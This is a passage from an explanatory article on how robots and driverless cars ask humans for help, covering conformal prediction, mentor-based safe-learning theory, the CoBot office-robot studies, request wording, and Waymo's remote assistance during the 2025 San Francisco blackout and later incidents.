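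| Target | Steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 13.3% |

Wang and colleagues then moved the model to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating it. It asked for help at 6% of steps and still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions. This result is encouraging, but conformal prediction does not guarantee it. The new missions may have been easier, since the model with ordinary training also completed more of them without help (59%, compared with 41% of the earlier missions).

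A harder test suggests that a change of environment does matter. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, studied simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. They first show that pooling the steps of all routes into one calibration set makes the cut-off too strict, because the models are nearly certain at most steps and these easy steps outnumber the hard ones. With an error target of 30%, two of the three scoring methods left two of the navigation models with only their top-ranked option at every step, so those robots would never have asked for help.

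Like KnowNo, ENCP uses one score per route, taken from the worst step. It also divides each step's score by (2 − the model's highest probability at that step), which lets more options survive when the model is unsure. Feliren and colleagues prove that the right option survives at every step of a route at the chosen rate, provided the calibration routes and the new ones come from the same source. When they split one pool of routes at random 300 times, the average rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. When they calibrated in some buildings and tested in others, the rate for whole routes fell below the target, but the rate for individual steps still met it.

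The helper's behaviour can change as well as the building. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that learns from an expert who steps in only some of the time. When the expert adopted a new way of doing the task, the robot's uncertainty rose halfway through the run until it asked for help. Two older methods asked for help less and learned the new strategy less well. The method handles changes in the expert's behaviour, but not wrong answers. Wang and colleagues and Feliren and colleagues both assume that the helper is always right.

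### When one mistake is final

Even a 1% error rate is too high if a single error cannot be undone. A robot that causes irreparable harm in 1% of its tasks has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without causing such harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies mathematically when an agent can keep the total risk low while asking for help less and less often.

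In their model, the agent faces a situation x_t at each of T time steps. It either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, a helper who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x at step t, if none has happened before. The product of these probabilities over all the steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If m(x) is the mentor's action and y_t the one the agent takes, the agent's "regret" is

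R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

which is how much more likely the mentor would have been to avoid catastrophe in the same situations. The aim is for the expected regret to approach zero as T grows, and for the share of steps with a question to approach zero too. The agent never observes the probabilities, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

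Ordinary learning algorithms try different actions and keep those that work. Researchers usually judge them by their average loss per step, which can shrink towards zero while the number of mistakes keeps growing. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps. Its mistake rate is only 1%, but if each mistake has a 5% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 0.6% chance of surviving them all.

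Caution alone does not solve the problem. A follow-up paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrates this with an example called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can find out which is which only by asking a mentor or by trying one, after which it is too late to switch.

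### Carrying advice over to similar situations

A mentor's answer would be of little use if it applied only to the exact situation in which the agent asked. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume what they call local generalization:

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here x is the current situation, x′ is one in which the mentor has given advice, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, and L is a fixed number. Following the old advice in the current situation therefore changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance.

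Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how one describes a situation. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped between those sizes, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the full description, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones in a way that reflects the differences that matter for safety.

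Even with this assumption, the first theorem shows that for any algorithm whose share of questions goes to zero, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. Advice about one section gives no information about the next, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them.

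The small risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1. A wrong guess then has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent has no advice for at least 9,000 of the sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it makes about 450,000 risky choices, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000.

The positive theorem excludes such cases by requiring the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies (rules that assign an action to each situation) that includes the mentor's. The class must have a finite VC dimension d, the largest number of situations for which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The situations must also arise with some randomness, measured by a number σ that is smaller when they can be more concentrated. This randomness is unnecessary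 if the class meets a stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, or for each member of a smaller set that approximates the class. It queries the mentor at random moments and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. At each step it picks a policy, favouring those with high weights, and checks whether the mentor has already recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it queries the mentor. The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the check limits the risk of each one.

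If n numbers describe each situation and D is the largest distance between any two, then up to constant factors

expected regret ≤ (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

expected questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) · log T + Dⁿ).

The first bound goes to zero as T grows, so the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor. The second grows more slowly than T if D stays bounded, so the agent asks for help at a smaller and smaller share of steps.

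An agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to rewards by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This comparison counts the lasting effects of a mistake. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step, but many earlier measures would count it as successful if it did as well as anyone can in Hell. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor on average. Both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T.

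### Limits of the mentor theorems

When situations are complicated, the limit on questions grows only slightly more slowly than T. Leaving out constant factors, the bound allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if one number describes each situation, but about 530,000 if ten numbers do. With ten numbers, it takes 10²² steps for the limit to fall to one question per ten steps. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could improve the bounds considerably, since it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

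The theorems also assume that the agent measures distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has built one. If the detector classifies a new danger as familiar, the agent acts without asking for help and the theorems no longer apply. The agent must also see everything relevant about its situation, so the theorems don't cover an obstacle hidden around a corner. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

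The results also depend on the mentor. The mentor can be imperfect, but the theorems only guarantee that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. The mentor must also answer every question before the agent has to act. Plaut and colleagues would like to extend the theory to agents without a mentor, which might learn from bad experiences that aren't catastrophic, just as someone who recovers from serious food poisoning may be more careful with food afterwards. Their current model can't represent this kind of learning, because the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

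## Getting help from people nearby

The mentor in these theorems answers every question in time, but a robot in a corridor can only ask whoever is nearby, and sometimes nobody is. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the CoBot robots to rely on help from people nearby. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, call the relationship symbiotic, meaning that the robot performs tasks for people and they help it in return. In their first example, a robot accompanies a visitor to a day of meetings. The robot can plan a route through the building, and the visitor can open doors, lift a cup of coffee and tell the robot where it is when it is lost.

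Veloso and colleagues later let the occupants of an office building book CoBot-2 for two hours every weekday over two weeks. More than 100 people registered. The robot completed 140 tasks on four floors and drove 8.7 km, delivering printouts, snacks and spoken messages. People who had booked a task, or were at its destination, helped the robot by loading and unloading objects and pressing a "Done" button on its screen. At the lift, the robot asked anyone who was there for help.

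| How CoBot-2 spent its time | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 6 h 17 min | 68% |
| Waiting for the people it was serving | 1 h 18 min | 14% |
| Waiting for help with the lift | 1 h 2 min | 11% |
| Waiting for someone to move out of the way | 36 min | 7% |

The robot therefore spent about a third of its time waiting for people, but 73 of its 140 tasks (52%) were impossible without their help. This count consists of 66 tasks that required the lift and seven in which somebody had to load an object for the robot to carry on a single floor. Pressing the "Done" button at the end of a task was less critical, since the robot marked the task as complete and left if nobody pressed it.

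### Going to find a helper

If nobody is at the lift, the robot can wait, which delays the task, or drive to an office and ask someone to walk back with it, which interrupts that person's work. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) first surveyed 50 people online about their preferences. In 60% of the answers about the lift, and 80% of those about making coffee in the kitchen, participants wanted the robot to look for help at that location before trying an office. It takes little extra effort for someone already pressing the lift button to press it for a robot too. Most participants were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help, and 17% would come from anywhere in the building.

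Participants were less willing to help if they were in a meeting, or if the robot had asked them recently or often. They also disliked making unnecessary trips. If nobody else was at the lift when they arrived, 69% would help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if someone else was already there.

CoBot therefore goes to the lift first and waits. If no help comes, it estimates the cost of trying each office and picks the cheapest. Leaving out a term for helpers who come but can't do the job, the expected cost of an office is

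T + α[A + w(R + hU) + (1 − w)F] + (1 − α)F.

T is the cost of driving to the office, and α is the probability that someone is in. A is the cost of interrupting that person, w is the probability that they agree, and R is the cost of walking to the lift. The probability that someone else is already at the lift is h, and U is the cost of fetching a helper unnecessarily. F is the cost of leaving without help. Strictly, F should be the cost of the best plan for the remaining offices, but there are too many possible sequences of offices to calculate this, so Rosenthal and Veloso use a fixed penalty.

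Suppose, with invented figures, that F is 20, A is 2 and hU is 1. A nearby office has T = R = 1, but the robot has already asked its occupant twice this week, so w is only 0.4. A more distant office has T = R = 3 and w = 0.8. If both occupants are in, the total is 1 + 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.8 for the nearby office and 3 + 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.2 for the distant one. The distant office has the lower total, so the robot should drive further to avoid bothering the same person again. If the distant occupant had only an even chance of being in, that office's total would be 17.6, and the robot should try the nearby one. In the real building, the robot used sensors in the offices to determine which ones were occupied.

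The robot still has to decide how long to wait at the lift. Rosenthal and Veloso treat this like the choice between renting and buying skis when you don't know how often you will ski. The standard answer is to rent until you have spent the price of a pair, and then buy. If fetching someone from an office takes three minutes, the robot waits three minutes and then goes to an office, so it never takes more than twice as long as if it had gone straight there.

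In a simulation with 28 offices, someone used the lift every five minutes on average on one floor and every ten minutes on another. A robot that only waited took that long to get help, while one that went straight to the offices almost always found help in under three minutes. CoBot's method fell between the two in speed, but it cut office visits by half on the busier floor and by 20% on the quieter one. The waiting rule alone would roughly account for these savings, because if people arrive at random, someone turns up within three minutes 45% of the time on the busier floor and 26% on the quieter one. The simulation assigned willingness to help at random, so it provides little evidence about whether the robot can predict who will agree.

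At first, the real robot got help sooner than the simulation would suggest. On 66 trips between floors, it waited one minute on average, because people were curious and often followed it around. Once the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds at the lift before leaving to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso compare this favourably with the five to ten minutes a robot would need if it only waited. But the 190 seconds don't include the trip to an office and back, so the real saving is smaller.

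A robot with arms can avoid some of these requests. In *A Humanoid Robot Asks Humans for Help to Navigate Elevators*, Arlt, Reister and colleagues programmed a humanoid to press the lift buttons itself and ask people for help only when they were in its way. They simulated seven situations 20 times each. This mixed strategy succeeded in 91% of runs, compared with 65% for always asking people to press the buttons and 47% for never asking for anything. Always asking failed every time nobody was there, but in the most crowded situation it succeeded in 85% of runs, compared with 55% for the mixed strategy. It was also faster when a person was already standing at the buttons.

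The simulated people always cooperated if they could, which favours both versions that ask for help. The real robot managed to press a button only about half the time, and the researchers had to hold the doors open, so for now it needs help at lifts even though it has arms.

### Choosing the words

CoBot-2 could use fixed sentences, such as a request to push the "up" button, because its designers knew where it would need help. Robots that assemble furniture can get stuck in many more ways. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a team of small wheeled robots that assembled an IKEA table in 48 steps. The assembly took about ten minutes without failures, but something went wrong roughly every two minutes.

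Before and after each step, the system checks whether the parts are where they should be. If a robot has tried to pick up a leg and isn't holding it, the system uses a list of remedies prepared in advance to work out what a person could do to fix this. It then has to turn the remedy into a sentence for the robot to speak. After speaking, the robot waits up to a minute and carries on by itself once the problem is gone.

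Understanding language means going from words to objects and actions. Inverse semantics goes the other way, starting from the action the robot needs and searching for words that will make a listener perform it. Tellex and colleagues reused a model, trained on requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly, that scores how well a sentence fits an action in a given scene. The simplest way to use it is to choose the sentence that fits the needed action best. This favours short, vague sentences, because every extra phrase is another chance for an imperfect fit. Their improved method also considers what else the listener might do. It chooses the sentence for which

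(fit with the needed action) / (sum of the fits with all possible actions)

is highest. This ratio estimates the probability that the listener does the right thing.

Suppose there are three table legs. The robot needs the white one on the black table, and there is another white leg and a black leg on the floor. In this invented example, "leg" fits each of them with a score of 0.9. "White" scores 0.9 for a white leg and 0.1 for a black one. "On the black table" scores 0.8 for the needed leg and 0.05 for the others. Multiplying the scores of the words gives:

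| Request | Needed leg | Other white leg | Black leg | Chance of getting the needed leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hand me the leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 33% |
| "Hand me the white leg" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 47% |
| "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 94% |

If the robot considered only how well each sentence fits the leg it needs, it would choose the first, and the listener would have to guess which leg it meant. Using the ratio, it would choose the third. If there were only one leg in the room, all three sentences would score 100% and the extra words would be unnecessary.

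Tellex and colleagues tested the sentences online. Participants saw a picture of a scene, read a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response. They would have been right 20% of the time by guessing.

| Request | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fill-in template ("Please hand me part 2") | 47% |
| Sentence that best fits the needed action | 52% |
| Sentence chosen with a model of the listener | 64% |
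| Sentence written by the researchers | 94% |

Modelling the listener clearly helped, but the method still did much worse than a careful human writer. Many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it, and the robot's small grammar had no phrase such as "next to" to distinguish the two. The template might also have done better if it had used names instead of part numbers, which meant nothing to the participants.

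The researchers then had 16 people work on their own assembly task while the robots built furniture nearby and occasionally asked for help. The robots said only "Please help me" to half of the participants and used the sentences chosen with the listener model for the other half. People in the second group made no errors in 78% of their interventions, compared with 57% in the first (p = 0.039), and found the robots much better at communicating what they needed. The share of problems solved within a minute rose from 70% to 80%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.174). People who heard only "Please help me" could try one thing after another until something worked, which took extra time but often solved the problem.

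"Please help me" is also a very weak alternative, so the study doesn't show how much the listener model improves on a reasonable fixed sentence. Bystanders also couldn't provide all the help the robots needed. Over four hours of sessions, the experimenters stepped in 39 times to prevent damage, stop endless loops or restart crashed software.

Knepper, Tellex and colleagues (2015) present the same approach in a journal article, *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help*. *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extends it to requests that mention the past, so a robot can ask for the cup that used to be in a certain place.

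### When the listener knows less than the robot

The listener model assumes that everyone understands a phrase the same way. A technician knows what a lidar sensor looks like, but a passer-by may not. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such knowledge matters with a browser game. One person, playing the robot, wrote a single request for help. Other people read it and tried to drive a robot to a hidden goal, connect two parts, find an object in a building, or find a room and make a repair there. Informed listeners saw labels or a guide to the controls, while uninformed listeners did the same task without them.

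The 62 writers produced 446 requests, and listeners acted on them in 1,302 trials. Informed listeners succeeded in 76.2% of their trials and uninformed ones in 47.9%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of information, because the two groups did not receive the same mix of requests. On the 321 requests that both kinds of listener tried, the rates were 76.9% and 60.1%, a gap of about 17 percentage points. This gap remained statistically significant in most of the checks that allowed for people taking part in several trials, but not when the researchers compared each listener's overall success rate (p = 0.076).

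The gap was largest when listeners had to connect two parts with made-up names such as "Vornak":

| How the request described the parts | Requests | Informed listeners | Uninformed listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| By name and appearance | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| By appearance only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

Listeners without labels couldn't work out which part was the Vornak by exploring, so a request that used only names was nearly useless to them. But listeners searching for an object learned each room's name when they entered it, and in that task the gap was small enough to be chance. Ekpo and colleagues conclude that a request should concentrate on what the listener can't easily find out alone. That seems right, although people who described the parts' appearance may also have written better requests in other ways. Many writers left out information that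 they knew a listener might lack.

Language models had the same difficulty. Ekpo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each write one request for each of eight scenes, and 70 people acted on these 24 requests in 560 trials. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed ones 57.5%.

Uninformed listeners succeeded 57.5% of the time with model-written requests and 47.9% of the time with requests written by people. Ekpo and colleagues don't conclude from this that the models write better for uninformed listeners, because they collected the two sets of data separately, with different groups of listeners, and changed details of the game along the way. There were also only 24 model-written requests, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted the result. The comparison also depends on which human-written requests are included. On those that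 both kinds of listener tried, uninformed listeners succeeded 60.1% of the time, slightly more often than with the models' requests. A fair test would assign listeners at random to human or model requests for the same scenes, during the same period.

Ekpo and colleagues also used adapted versions of the two inverse-semantics methods to pick one human-written request for each of the eight scenes. Averaged over the scenes, the method without a listener model picked requests that worked for 87.5% of informed listeners and 25% of uninformed ones. The method with a single model of the average listener picked requests that worked for 62.5% of each group. Eight scenes are too few to say which method is better, but the result illustrates how designing for an average listener may help one group at the expense of the other. A robot could avoid this by estimating what the person in front of it knows.

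The game is a hard test because the listener gets only one message. A listener who doesn't know what a Vornak is can't ask, and the robot can't see them reach for the wrong part and correct them. Ekpo and colleagues chose this design because a conversation could have made up for a bad request and hidden its faults. Someone helping a real robot may also act at once without asking anything. Still, some people in the furniture study responded with questions, which the robots could not answer. A robot that could answer, or just point, might close much of the gap.

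The game was easy in other respects. The listeners were paid volunteers with nothing else to do, and 65% of the participants who named a field worked or studied in computing, engineering or robotics, so passers-by might do much worse.

### Whether people are willing to help

Even a clear request fails if nobody stops to help. CoBot waited longer for help after the novelty had worn off, which suggests that short trials overestimate how readily people help. Rosenthal and Veloso tried to plan for this by lowering the estimated willingness of people the robot had asked recently or often. But their evidence is survey participants' predictions of what they would do, and someone who says they would leave their desk to help a robot may not do so when busy.

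People have different reasons to help. Those who had booked CoBot-2 wanted their task to succeed and usually responded quickly. But people who had never booked it also helped at the lift.

The way a robot asks also affects whether people help. *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, the guide robot study mentioned earlier, found that people helped more when the robot told them what it could not do, but not when it told them what it intended to do. According to Ekpo and colleagues, Yu and colleagues compared verbal, emotional and playful requests and found that the type of request affected people's willingness to help and their experience of the robot. However, a request that gets someone to stop may not tell them what to do, so a playful robot might attract a helper who doesn't know which button to press.

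### The objection that this is unpaid work

When a delivery robot gets stuck in snow and a passer-by pushes it free, the company keeps the delivery fee and saves the cost of sending an employee, while the passer-by gets nothing. A minute hardly matters to one person, but the total can be large. If a company had 2,000 robots and each needed a one-minute push every day, the public would do more than 33 hours of free work daily, about as much as four full-time employees.

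Symbiotic autonomy offers an answer to this objection, since Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso define it as a relationship that benefits both sides. The answer works fairly well for CoBot-2 because anyone in the building could register to use it, so a person who held the lift door one day might have the robot deliver a parcel the next. It works less well on a public pavement, where the person who frees the robot may never use the service. Cheaper deliveries might benefit the neighbourhood, but the helper has no say in that arrangement.

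Defenders could also point out that the help is voluntary and usually takes little effort. People hold doors for strangers without expecting payment, and some enjoy helping a robot. This is a good reply when refusing has no consequences, as with a robot waiting beside a lift. It is much weaker when a stuck robot blocks the pavement, because a wheelchair user may then have to move it or find someone who will. The effort also isn't always small. Leaving one's desk or pushing a heavy machine through snow takes much more effort than pressing a button one was going to press anyway.

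The objection therefore seems strongest when a company plans on free help from people who get nothing in return and can't easily refuse. The company could meet much of the objection by paying for a reliable alternative and treating bystanders' help as a bonus. As a modest version of this, CoBot-2 emailed the research group if it had waited more than five minutes for help. Paid remote staff can be the backup when a robot needs a decision, but somebody still has to go in person to free a robot stuck in snow.

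## Remote operators who help many vehicles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, pays remote staff to answer requests for help from its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. So few people can help so many cars because most cars don't need help at any one moment. But in an emergency, hundreds of cars may need it at once.

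### From question to answer

In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that goes on driving itself. The exchange usually goes like this:

1. The vehicle's software meets something it can't settle and sends a question, such as whether a bus ahead has its stop signals on.
2. An agent looks at the scene and answers. Waymo's agents don't watch any vehicle continuously, so they may have to judge a situation without having seen it develop.
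3. The software follows the advice or rejects it.
4. If the vehicle can't reach an agent in time, it should stop somewhere safe, typically at the side of the road. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition".

Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit, which is probably much less time than the agent needs to look and decide.

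A safe stop is the backup when everything else fails, so its definition matters. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard on driving automation should set a minimum for what counts as one. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which means that within its operating area it must cope with failures and stop safely without a human driver. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Senator Markey's office adds in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that the companies assume a car can get off the road without advice, which may be untrue in the situation that led the car to request it.

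Some remote staff can do more than advise. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

The number of robots that one person can serve is called the "fan-out". If a vehicle drives for a time D between questions, and each question takes a person a time H, the fan-out is at most

(D + H) / H.

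Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to answer a question from a car. One operator can then serve up to 181 cars if each sends a question after every hour of driving, but at most four if each sends one after every minute.

For a whole team, the useful number is the load, the share of its capacity that the questions use up:

load = request rate × handling time / number of agents.

If each question takes 20 seconds to answer, 70 agents can answer 210 a minute. If 3,000 vehicles each send one question an hour, 50 arrive every minute, and the agents are busy about 24% of the time.

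Cars wait much less when a fleet shares a team of agents. If questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, cars wait three minutes on average for a single agent at 90% load. With a team of 70 at the same load, the average wait is less than three seconds, because at least one agent is almost always about to finish. Even at 99% load, it is under half a minute. But because waits stay short until the team is nearly overwhelmed, operators can't rely on them as a warning.

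Now suppose that a blackout makes 800 cars each need an answer after every minute of driving. That is about the size of Waymo's Bay Area fleet in December 2025, which Jacobs puts at more than 800 in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. The rest of the example is invented. The agents complete 3.5 answers a second, so each car gets one every 800 / 3.5 ≈ 229 seconds. It spends 60 of those seconds driving and 20 getting help, so it waits an average of 149 seconds, or about 2.5 minutes. At any moment, about 210 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 520 are waiting. The queue stops growing at that point only because waiting cars don't make new requests.

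The share of time that cars spend driving would rise from 26% to 52% if the company doubled the number of agents, halved the time per question, or let cars drive twice as long before they ask. A company can't hire and train 70 people during a blackout, so changing the software to ask less often is probably the quickest of these remedies, but it also removes some of the human checks.

The example makes the pessimistic assumption that every car is in the dark part of the city and the optimistic assumption that agents all over the world have no other work.

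### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

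The trouble took hours to build up. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain later told the city's supervisors that the cars had handled the early stages with few problems. By the evening, requests for help from the cars were increasing, and the remote team could not keep up. A large shared team would be expected to fail this way, because waits stay short until nearly all the operators are busy and then quickly become long.

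A San Francisco Chronicle article, republished by the trade magazine Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), gives a timeline. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that it was still carrying passengers. At 5:46 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. The mayor kept sending locations of stranded cars, and at 8:24 p.m. the co-chief executive replied that all of them were clear.

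After a hearing in March, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) summarised the harm. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews removed at least two themselves. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly a count of stoppages rather than separate cars, since it is nearly twice the size of the local fleet. Frances Wang reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or longer. Dividing the number of stoppages by the 7,000 junctions wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car could stop for two minutes at a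 dark traffic light and then cross successfully.

Smith suggested three explanations before Waymo published its own. The blackout might have cut the wireless link, the cars might have rejected all the advice they got, or the company might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account confirms a backlog but doesn't show whether agents answered the requests in a sensible order. Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car's request first achieves nothing if it can't move until the car in front does.

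Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It said it had introduced these requests during its early deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet. By March it could alert all its cars to a regional outage, so that they would not need to contact an agent at dark traffic lights. It also told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training. It would not tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had per car, or when it would add capacity, although it had published worldwide staffing figures in February.

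William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo and argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without confirmation. But Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said in a Reuters report republished by Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. With the invented figures above, keeping all 800 cars moving would take at least 200 agents, nearly three times as many as Waymo had worldwide, and most of them would be idle on a normal day.

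Riggs seems right about dark traffic lights, since the cars crossed thousands of them, and Waymo's change goes in the direction he suggests. The change makes the fleet more robust against a disturbance Waymo now expects, but it may do little against others. Carnegie Mellon University autonomous vehicle researcher Philip Koopman called the blackout a warning shot and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. An earthquake could put rubble on the roads and bring down the mobile network, so cars would need help more often and be able to reach fewer operators.

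### Later emergencies

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic around San Francisco's Presidio park after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power. Those cars needed towing because remote advice can't recharge a battery. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework* (2026) relays a San Francisco Chronicle report that one disabled car held up a line of other robotaxis, which waited behind it instead of driving around. A resident told the Chronicle that human drivers then queued behind the robotaxis until they realised they had to overtake. Waymo blamed extreme congestion.

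Floods exposed a different weakness, because a car that doesn't recognise the water ahead doesn't ask remote agents about it. In April an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept into a creek. The company then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A month later a journalist's 20-minute ride through a storm in Atlanta took two and a half hours. Her car got stuck in water three times and once entered a flooded road at normal speed, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The agents could help only after the car was stuck. Waymo uses official weather alerts as one of its warnings, but the streets flooded before the alert went out.

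On 18 November heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, and Waymo paused its Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five cars got stuck. In Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), a passenger describes sitting at a flooded junction for half an hour before operators remotely moved the car into the right-hand lane. The journalist in Atlanta also said that an agent had to reverse her car out of the water twice. Both accounts seem to conflict with Waymo's statement that it doesn't rely on remote drivers, but they don't settle the matter, because a passenger can't easily tell whether an agent is steering or has suggested a path that the software then follows.

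Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping cars in the depot avoids requests for remote help. This seems a sensible response to a forecast, particularly since the mayor was urging people not to travel, but a blackout or an earthquake usually comes without a forecast.

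Remote agents sometimes need help themselves. They can't shake a sleeping passenger awake as a taxi driver could, so if the passenger doesn't respond to a voice from the car's speakers, company rules often require the agent to call emergency services. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. If the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack, yet only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital. The objection to unpaid help from passers-by applies here too, because taxpayers fund the emergency response. Smith told the newspaper that companies lose much of their incentive to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

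### When the advice is wrong

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop, and that it sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

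The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer, but it does show that the ability to reject advice gave no protection here. Software can reject an instruction that contradicts its sensor data, such as one to drive through a wall. This car had asked because it couldn't settle the question itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

It could still have treated the answer as evidence instead of an instruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 80% and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance is

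(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%.

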